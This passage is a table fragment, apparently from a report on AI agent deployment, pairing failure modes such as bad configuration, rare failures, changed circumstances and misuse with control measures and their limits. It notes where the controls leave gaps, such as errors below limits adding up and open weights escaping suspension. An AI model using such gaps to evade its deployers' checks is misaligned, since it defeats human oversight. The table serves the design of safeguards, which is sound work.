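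| Bad configuration | A new line in the prompt makes the agent hasty | The deployer's own tests, with a change plan that sends unplanned changes to a new review | The deployer may not know that the developer has changed something |
| Rare failure | One run in 100,000 issues a disastrous policy | Limits and checks on each action, with sign-off for the largest | Small errors below the limit can add up |
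| Changed circumstances | An inspector finds a new fault after an underwriter approves a property | A check of the facts immediately before the action | It covers only facts that somebody has listed, so the deployer must also monitor results |
| Misuse | A customer uses a model to break into other companies' computers | Vetted access, with power to suspend the account | Nobody can suspend a user who runs open weights |
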